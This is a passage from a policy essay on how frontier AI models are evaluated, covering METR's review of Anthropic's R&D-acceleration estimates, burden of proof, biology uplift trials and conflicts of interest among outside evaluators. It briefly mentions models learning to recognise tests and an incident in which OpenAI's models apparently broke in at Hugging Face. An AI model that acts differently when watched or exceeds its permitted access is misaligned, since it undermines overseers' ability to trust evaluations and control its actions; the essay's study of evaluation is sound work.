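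Testers have to switch off Heron's safety filter to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy, but they should leave it on to find out what an ordinary customer could do. The second result holds only while the filter works as well in the product as it did in the test. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters on its models. A test with working classifiers would have misrepresented the product during those months.

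Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR measures the difficulty of many of its programming tasks by paying programmers to do them and timing the work. One task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a program for testing share trades, which takes a person about eight hours. On this scale, OpenAI's early model GPT-2 could do tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take about three hours. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, METR knows the model is capable but can't measure how capable, and writing harder tasks may mean paying people for days of work on each. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on publicly available models, warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

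This is a serious problem for developers because they mostly use tests to rule dangers out. Heron's 52 out of 100 is some evidence that it lacks certain skills. A score of 98 would have removed that evidence without showing that Heron was dangerous, since the questions might have been too easy. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, as Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) found in *Measuring alignment eval tells* when they compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests.

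### Asking the staff instead

In late 2025 Anthropic said that models scored near the maximum on all its tests of AI research ability. It also reported its heaviest AI users' estimates of how much AI had raised their own productivity. The median estimate was that AI had doubled it, and the mean was more than triple, according to posts by Hjalmar Wijk that wunan reproduced in *wunan's Shortform* on LessWrong. Wijk suspected that the figures were inflated but saw very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon.

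People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but felt that they had worked faster. The tools have improved so much since then that this result is out of date, but the gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

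It can also be unclear what a survey answer means. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offered one straightforward reading, that the company would be equally happy with no AI and technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour. The post described a gain of that size as very unlikely. An engineer who answers "four times" may only mean that she writes code four times as fast, while meetings and waiting for experiments to finish may not speed up as much. Counting code doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the true gain.

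In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its claim that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument, with access to some non-public material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

METR thought that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's other main objection was that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

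Small samples and miscounted answers can matter more than they seem to. Suppose Heron's developer asks 12 engineers whether Heron could replace a junior researcher. Eleven say no, one leaves the question blank, and the company reports 12 noes. Even if 24% of all its engineers thought Heron could do the job, eleven chosen at random would all say no about one time in twenty. The twelfth engineer may have left the question blank because she wasn't sure.

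METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by then it had other evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. METR's own tests suggested this, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating such research. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* kept METR's verdict on the argument after accounting for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

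Anthropic had therefore reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. The survey could have produced the same reassuring results if Opus 4.6 had been more dangerous, and some of the other evidence supporting the conclusion became available only after the model's release.

### Slightly less than two

Anthropic later changed its threshold for automated AI research, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, summarises the new version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). It has two conditions:

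1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is "plausibly attributable" to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The August report rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. METR received the private version as well. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and it considered this more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed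 this factor of 2 overall".

Both versions are defensible descriptions of the same evidence, but a legislator who saw only the public wording would think Anthropic was below its threshold, while one who saw the private wording would think it might be above. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

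In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by that date. The two judgments are consistent, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

### How METR measured the acceleration

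On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, so their main measurement relied on Anthropic's own test results, which METR analysed independently.

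The measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and found that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong (dprkay, 2026) puts the trend at 29 points a year. If that is the newer slope, the older one was about 15 points a year.

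That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Choices in the analysis matter at least as much. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do.

Including unreleased models, by contrast, raises the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares METR's figure with Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7 and attributes the increase to the newer internal models. An outsider with access only to the public models would therefore have seen a smaller acceleration. Dprkay tried fitting a line that allows for a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a steeper slope.

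| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses of the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Dprkay's line with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

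Anthropic had run into the same difficulty in its own analysis of Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on where it placed the bend in the line. A company that wanted a higher or lower estimate could have moved the bend to get it.

METR's overall judgement applies to "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks whose answers can be graded. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex real work. But Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities. Anthropic also compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compares it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in that period, METR's ratio could exceed two while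 the company was still below its own threshold.

### Whether AI caused it

Even a confirmed doubling would meet only the first of Anthropic's two conditions. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part at the end of 2025.

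If AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, it accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would by itself have raised the pace to 1.72 times the original. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the original. Anthropic's wording does not seem to require that AI alone double the pace, only that AI be a plausible cause, but a regulator could write a stricter condition.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Coding assistants were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024, but it did by about the same amount in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

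This is a good objection because it also predicts a lasting change in slope. METR's data from newer models make a one-time jump less likely, but they don't distinguish a permanent gain due to better training from one due to AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributed the acceleration it found in three of four measures to reasoning models, which fits nostalgebraist's account. METR may have had a good answer in its interviews and internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

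Staff estimates do not settle the question either. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, the average estimate was that Anthropic's best internal model made employees about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Still, working 12 times as fast is compatible with doubling the pace of progress. In Cotra's simple model, part of the progress comes from growth in computing power, which has not sped up. To double the total, researchers would have to improve their methods two to three times as fast. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important for finding improvements. With the same amount of computing power, the rate of improvement then rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find. Her estimate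 is close to the employees' answer, but she considers it very uncertain.

Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The same week, the company said in its S-1, the document a firm files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. AP (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

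### Who has to prove what

Suppose a law requires a company to take some further step, such as stronger security, once AI has doubled the pace of its research. METR's estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so whether Anthropic must act depends on what the law requires the evidence to show. If the law requires action only when the evidence shows that the pace has more than doubled, Anthropic can carry on, because the interval includes values below 2. If the law requires action unless the evidence shows that the pace has less than doubled, Anthropic must act, because the interval also includes values above 2.

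More data would probably not help soon. To show that a pace of 1.9 is below 2, METR would have to cut the upper margin of error from 0.9 to less than 0.1, a factor of about nine. Errors of this kind usually shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so METR would need roughly 80 times as many models. By the time Anthropic had built them, the pace would almost certainly have changed.

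A third possibility is to act on the best estimate, which at 1.9 would let the company carry on. This rule doesn't account for how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Treating METR's interval as a rough spread of probability around 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Acting is then better on average if missing a real doubling would be more than one and a half times as harmful as a false alarm. A false alarm might mean a few weeks of extra security work, while a missed warning could leave a government unprepared for much more capable models. The comparison would be less one-sided if acting meant halting all training, because a false alarm would then do more harm.

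The burden of proof also affects how carefully a developer tests. If someone must prove danger before the developer has to act, small samples and vague surveys help the developer by making danger harder to prove. A developer that must prove safety has a reason to pay for better tests. This is a strong argument for placing the burden on the developer, at least for precautions that cost little.

Requiring developers to prove that they are below a threshold would work poorly as a general rule. No test can rule out a catastrophic ability, and a company whose true pace was 1.6 might have to keep proving for years that it was below 2. A sensible law could ask for modest steps, such as closer monitoring and a report to officials, as soon as a crossing was plausible, and require stronger evidence before it stopped a release. An early-warning threshold suits the lower standard of proof.

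Developers already decide for themselves where the burden of proof lies. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, without proof that it had reached that level. Anthropic leaned the other way in August, when it said publicly that it was "not yet" at a factor of two. Its draft federal bill places the burden of proof on the government. A regulator that adopts a company's threshold may also adopt its burden of proof, even if nobody has written one down.

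### Novices in a laboratory

Biology has a much stronger kind of test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Random assignment made the groups similar apart from the AI, so the trial could measure what the AI added. It also measured what people did in the laboratory, which 100 multiple-choice questions cannot do.

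The AI made no significant difference. In the group that used it, 5.2% of people (about four) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those who had only the internet. With so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. An analysis that pooled the individual tasks suggested that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), so AI could have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

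The trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. It does not show how much a late-2026 model would help a novice, or whether people with another year of practice using AI would benefit more. It also tested beginners, so it provides little information about how much AI could help a trained virologist.

A trial like this takes months to run and analyse, and a company that had to repeat it for every model would often finish after its next model was ready. Researchers could still run one every year or so and compare the results with those of the quick tests that companies use before each release. If models that did well on Heron's 100 questions also helped people in the laboratory, a regulator would have much more reason to trust the questions. If they didn't help, the developer would have to explain why it set its limit at 60.

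Some decisions will have to rest on weaker evidence. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its biology thresholds, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. Nobody can responsibly ask experts to invent a novel weapon to see whether the model helps, so the company has to rely on substitutes for that test.

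In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because a model just below the limit may have a successor far above it, and the company would be testing that successor with questions it wrote for weaker models. A regulator could allow for this by setting the limit well below the level it fears, much as companies following the EU's Code have to leave a margin for error. The margin would have to be larger than the biggest jump likely between rounds of testing, and nobody yet knows how large that is.

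## Whether choosing and paying the evaluator biases the result

When a result is close to a limit, it can depend on small judgements, such as whether a refused question counts as a right answer. An outside evaluator still has to make these judgements, and may need the developer's money, its permission to test the next model, or a job there later. Studies of pollution audits, drug trials and bond ratings suggest that this kind of dependence softens findings, in one case by a great deal. There is no comparable experiment on AI evaluators, so how much of this applies to them depends on how closely they resemble the evaluators in those studies.

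### How an honest evaluator can become lenient

Egret, the invented rival of Heron, answered 52 of 100 laboratory questions correctly and refused 12. Suppose a law requires its developer to hire an outside evaluator, and to add a filter if the score is above 60. Five firms offer to run the same test, but they disagree about how many of the refused questions Egret could have answered correctly. Their estimates are none, three, six, nine and twelve, so their scores for Egret would be 52, 55, 58, 61 and 64.

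Two of the five firms would put Egret over the limit. A developer that knows the firms' habits can hire one of the other three and be sure of passing. No firm has changed its opinion to please anyone, but the two strict ones will get less work, and after a few years they will probably have closed or started counting refusals differently.

An evaluator that wants to be rehired has a more direct reason to be lenient. It might earn $500,000 a year from one developer, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a limited audit, and have a 90% chance of renewal each year. A renewal would then bring in ten years' fees on average, or $5 million, counting the renewals that follow. If a harsh report cut the chance of the next renewal from 90% to 60%, the evaluator would lose $1.5 million in expected income, three times the audit fee. The FRONTIER Act's ban on fees that depend on the result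 wouldn't remove this incentive, because this year's fee is fixed and the loss comes from later years' fees.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe further ties between evaluators and AI companies in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Evaluators recruit from these companies, and the recruits may own shares they cannot yet sell. Other staff may later take jobs at a company they have assessed. The paper's cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

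An evaluator can refuse payment and still depend on the developer. METR has said it takes no funding from the leading AI companies (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). But METR acknowledges on its website that these companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR also did its November study inside Anthropic, which does not have to invite it back.

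Developers may have more influence over evaluators through access than through payment, because a donor can replace a lost fee but cannot let an evaluator into Anthropic's offices. Public funding does not solve the problem either, since UK AISI is a government body and still missed the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1.

Evaluators also have a reason to be honest, because a reputation for honesty is valuable to them. Developers pay for outside evaluation partly to convince customers and officials, and an evaluator that never finds anything wrong will convince few of them. This discourages lenient reports, but only if outsiders can tell them from fair ones. In the Indian state of Gujarat, outsiders couldn't do so until a group of economists had the measurements repeated.

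### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Normally, each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

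Everyone involved told the economists that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had serious safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost around 40,000 rupees ($800), so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

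The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. The researchers put about half the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced, typically about ten days later, and repeated a random fifth of the readings.
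4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors under the old system. The most striking results were for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but according to the repeated readings, 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeated ones. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking too good.

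Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80% but did not end it. Of the auditors' dust readings, 39% still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeated readings at the same group of plants.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement wasn't due to more honest firms joining the new system. Changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors made a large difference, at least in Gujarat, although some psychologists had argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest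 plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Because the plants were assigned at random, the trial shows that the new system caused these changes, but it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a firm with a reputation for leniency would keep attracting clients even if someone re-checked its work, and without re-checks a plant could make side payments to an assigned auditor. Duflo and colleagues also have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. A government that copied only the central fund could not assume it would get the same result.

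Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. AI evaluators differ from the Gujarat auditors in some ways that should make them more honest. Many publish their methods under their own names and care about their scientific reputations, while some of the auditors seem to have sold little more than paperwork.

Other differences put more pressure on AI evaluators. A Gujarat audit team could serve up to 15 plants a year, so it could bear to lose one client. There are roughly five leading AI developers, so an evaluator that offends one may lose a fifth of its possible work. AI evaluations are also harder to re-check. An inspector can return to a chimney with the same instrument, but no instrument can measure whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and a second evaluator needs the developer's permission to test Egret without its filter.

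Gujarat's old system also seems to have had more safeguards than some of the new AI laws, such as the one in Illinois. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers can lose their licences, but auditors in Gujarat faced a similar threat, and it had little effect while nobody repeated their measurements.

### Drug companies and their trials

Medicine has far more data than Gujarat, but from weaker designs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers for the Cochrane collaboration, which reviews medical evidence. Each paper compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

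Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The data were too limited to show whether sponsorship affected the reporting of side effects.

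This pattern doesn't prove that money changed the results. A company that knows its drugs well might pay mainly for trials it expects to succeed, so sponsored trials would look better even if everyone ran them fairly. Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings, a stronger claim than this comparison can support. They rated the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality.

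They found that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). This is harder to explain by a careful choice of drugs, because a better drug should produce better results but gives nobody a reason to write a conclusion that goes beyond them.

The sponsored studies matched the others on most standard measures of quality and did better on blinding, which keeps people in the trial from knowing who receives which treatment. A reviewer with an ordinary quality checklist would therefore have missed whatever caused the difference. The choice of question could explain part of it. For example, an equally careful test of Heron would have looked much more reassuring if its developer had compared it with rival models.

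More recent figures suggest that partial outside funding reduces bias somewhat. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The share was 93% when only company employees had analysed the data and 87% otherwise, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Inviting an outsider to analyse a developer's data might likewise change little if the developer has already designed the test.

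Drug sponsors often run the trials themselves, so these numbers are at least as relevant to developers' own tests as to tests by hired evaluators. They are a reason to expect some bias in both, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how large it would be for AI.

### Bond ratings and who pays for them

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began to charge the companies whose bonds it rated, as its competitor Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this switch to test whether ratings depend on who pays for them.

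While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After S&P switched to charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because S&P could expect higher fees or because the borrower was weaker. If S&P had simply become more optimistic about the economy that year, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

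This comparison is much better evidence of cause than one between agencies that have always worked differently, though it isn't a randomised trial. It also applies quite well to AI evaluation, because a credit rating, like a safety assessment, is an expert's judgement about a future failure. It doesn't show which of the two agencies was right before the switch, since Moody's may have been too generous or S&P too strict.

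Later research makes it doubtful that changing who pays would by itself produce better ratings. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies that charge borrowers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. Neither method of payment led to consistently stricter or more accurate ratings. Among the agencies paid by borrowers, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

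Egan-Jones, whose clients are investors, also has a conflict of interest. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* reports that Egan-Jones gave more optimistic and less accurate ratings to companies whose bonds more of its clients held. Some institutions are allowed to buy only bonds with good ratings, so a generous rating lets them hold riskier bonds that pay more.

An AI evaluator that stops taking developers' money will be exposed to the interests of whoever funds it instead. A ministry may hope that the company being tested will build a data centre in the country. A charitable donor may own shares in the company, or may have donated out of fear of AI and expect the evaluator to report dangers.

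### A standard that evaluators wrote for themselves

AI companies are expanding their use of outside evaluators, but Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many people question the field's independence. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors they select. This leaves out UK AISI and CAISI, though both also need a developer's consent.

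Evaluators have tried to answer such doubts with a common standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations founded and chaired by the nonprofit research group Transluce, whose *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that METR staff contributed to AEF-1. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules on their own independence, much as developers write frameworks for their own models.

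AEF-1 comes with a checklist that evaluators can complete for each assessment. Under the standard, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest, such as a competitor owning shares in it, and must state whether anyone on the project is also working for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were among the first to adopt AEF-1.

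In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its list of conditions, for evaluators who work inside companies, is shorter and in some ways stricter. It rules out ownership or governance by a leading AI company, other significant business with one, and any payment that depends on the findings. It also calls for funding that evaluators can still count on after an unflattering report. The funding condition is aimed at the problem of renewal, which a ban on result-based fees does not address, but the letter leaves open who would provide the money.

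### The gaps in the checklist

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these promises are far too weak. After he criticised the Forum's ties to the AI industry in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), people involved in the project referred him to AEF-1. On 3 December 2026 he published a second post, about the loopholes in AEF-1.

His best example is the question about employment, which covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals have long asked for more disclosure. *PNAS*, for instance, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

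Bak-Coleman gives three cases in which he believes a better question would have mattered:

- One of the evaluators in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded that nobody was working for both.
- METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which assessed OpenAI among others, credited a researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The checklist did not mention it.
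- A report by Transluce on mental health tested OpenAI's model GPT-4o. One of its authors had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the system card for that same model.

These cases are not equally serious. Someone discussing a salary with Anthropic has something to lose from a harsh report about the company. A former employee may have nothing to lose unless she kept her shares, and she may know better than anyone where to look for problems. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures. METR deserves credit for telling its readers about a conflict that the standard question should have revealed but didn't.

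None of the three cases shows that anyone softened a finding, and METR has published some that were unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, for instance, METR (2026) found the argument in Anthropic's risk report inadequate, which suggests that METR was not concerned only with being invited back.

An evaluator can publish a few critical reports and still be quite biased. Auditors hired by Gujarat's factories reported some plants over the dust limit, but far fewer than actually exceeded it. To find out whether METR is too lenient, another evaluator would have to repeat its work with the same access but no hope of being asked again.

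AEF-1 forbids the developer under test from having financial control over the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman points out that it does not expressly forbid control by a rival developer. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman accepts that nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

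An evaluator with ties to a developer's rival could be too harsh, which would mislead a regulator as much as being too lenient. For a similar problem, American heart specialists have a rule that guideline panel members with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendation.

Bak-Coleman also gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who has given his sister his shares in the company he is testing. A charity set up by their father, an investor in the company, funds his work, and during the evaluation his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. None of the checklist's specific questions covers any of this. The standard also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would report all of these. Specific questions are more useful for less conscientious evaluators, who would have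 to lie to hide a conflict instead of just leaving it out.

His objection about future access is the hardest to address by improving the disclosure form. Every evaluator who works inside a company hopes to return, so all of them would give the same answer if asked. Disclosure helps readers tell conflicted evaluators from independent ones, but this group may have no independent evaluators.

### Donors, friends and a shared outlook

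Evaluators that refuse developers' money mostly need donors, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets those donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He traced the connections between the Forum's members, their funders and the industry. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI catastrophes. Page Hedley, for example, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme of Longview Philanthropy, one of these charities.

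Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators called themselves "Cleaner Futures". The comparison raises a fair question about trust, but it is less useful for predicting which way an evaluator would lean. A donor with shares in Anthropic would lose money if a damning report frightened investors, while a donor who fears that AI could kill everyone might be disappointed by a reassuring one, and the same person can be both. Readers would need to know a donor's holdings and aims even to guess the direction of any bias.

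Bak-Coleman quotes a sensible test from METR's own policy, which says staff should write down every potential conflict of interest and ask whether publishing it would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks that the web of donors fails this test. His argument concerns both what influences evaluators and how the public sees them. He can make the second point without showing that any report was wrong, because a government that relies on outside evaluators needs people to believe them.

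The White House has raised similar doubts. According to Curi, some officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, and critics have singled out individuals at METR for their links to effective altruism. METR investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, and one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. If so, the two roles did not overlap, but under a rule that covered relatives and job offers, it would also matter when discussions about the post began.

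AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluate models. A team that excluded everybody who had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, or was married to someone who had, would indeed lose many of the people most likely to notice a badly designed test. But the shortage of experts only explains why conflicts of interest are common, and doesn't make them less likely to affect a judgement. The smaller the community, the more an evaluator risks by offending someone in it.

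The alternative evaluators that have been suggested also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk proposed that AI companies in the United States and China review one another's models. They would have the expertise, but each would gain from a competitor's bad result, or might review a competitor leniently in return for the same treatment. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, and their commercial ties would need as much scrutiny as any other evaluator's.

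A contractor may still notice what a safety researcher would not, because people with different jobs worry about different failures. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Axios that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes software with security holes. A shared outlook probably affects which tests evaluators run more than how they score them. An evaluator who agrees with Heron's developer that biology and hacking are the main dangers will not test for mass manipulation. She would have nothing to declare on a conflict-of-interest form, since she would leave it out even without a fee or job offer.

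The Forum's open letter recommends that companies admit several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is one of the Forum's members with few of the ties that Bak-Coleman describes. Its staff warn that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Adding evaluators will help only if some come from outside the group that shares those ties. Two evaluators who trained at the same company would probably both test Heron's virology carefully and not think to check its bookkeeping.

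## Who controls access and publication

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can examine only what the developer shows it, and usually needs the developer's consent to publish anything confidential. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders far more access. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the same pledge on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

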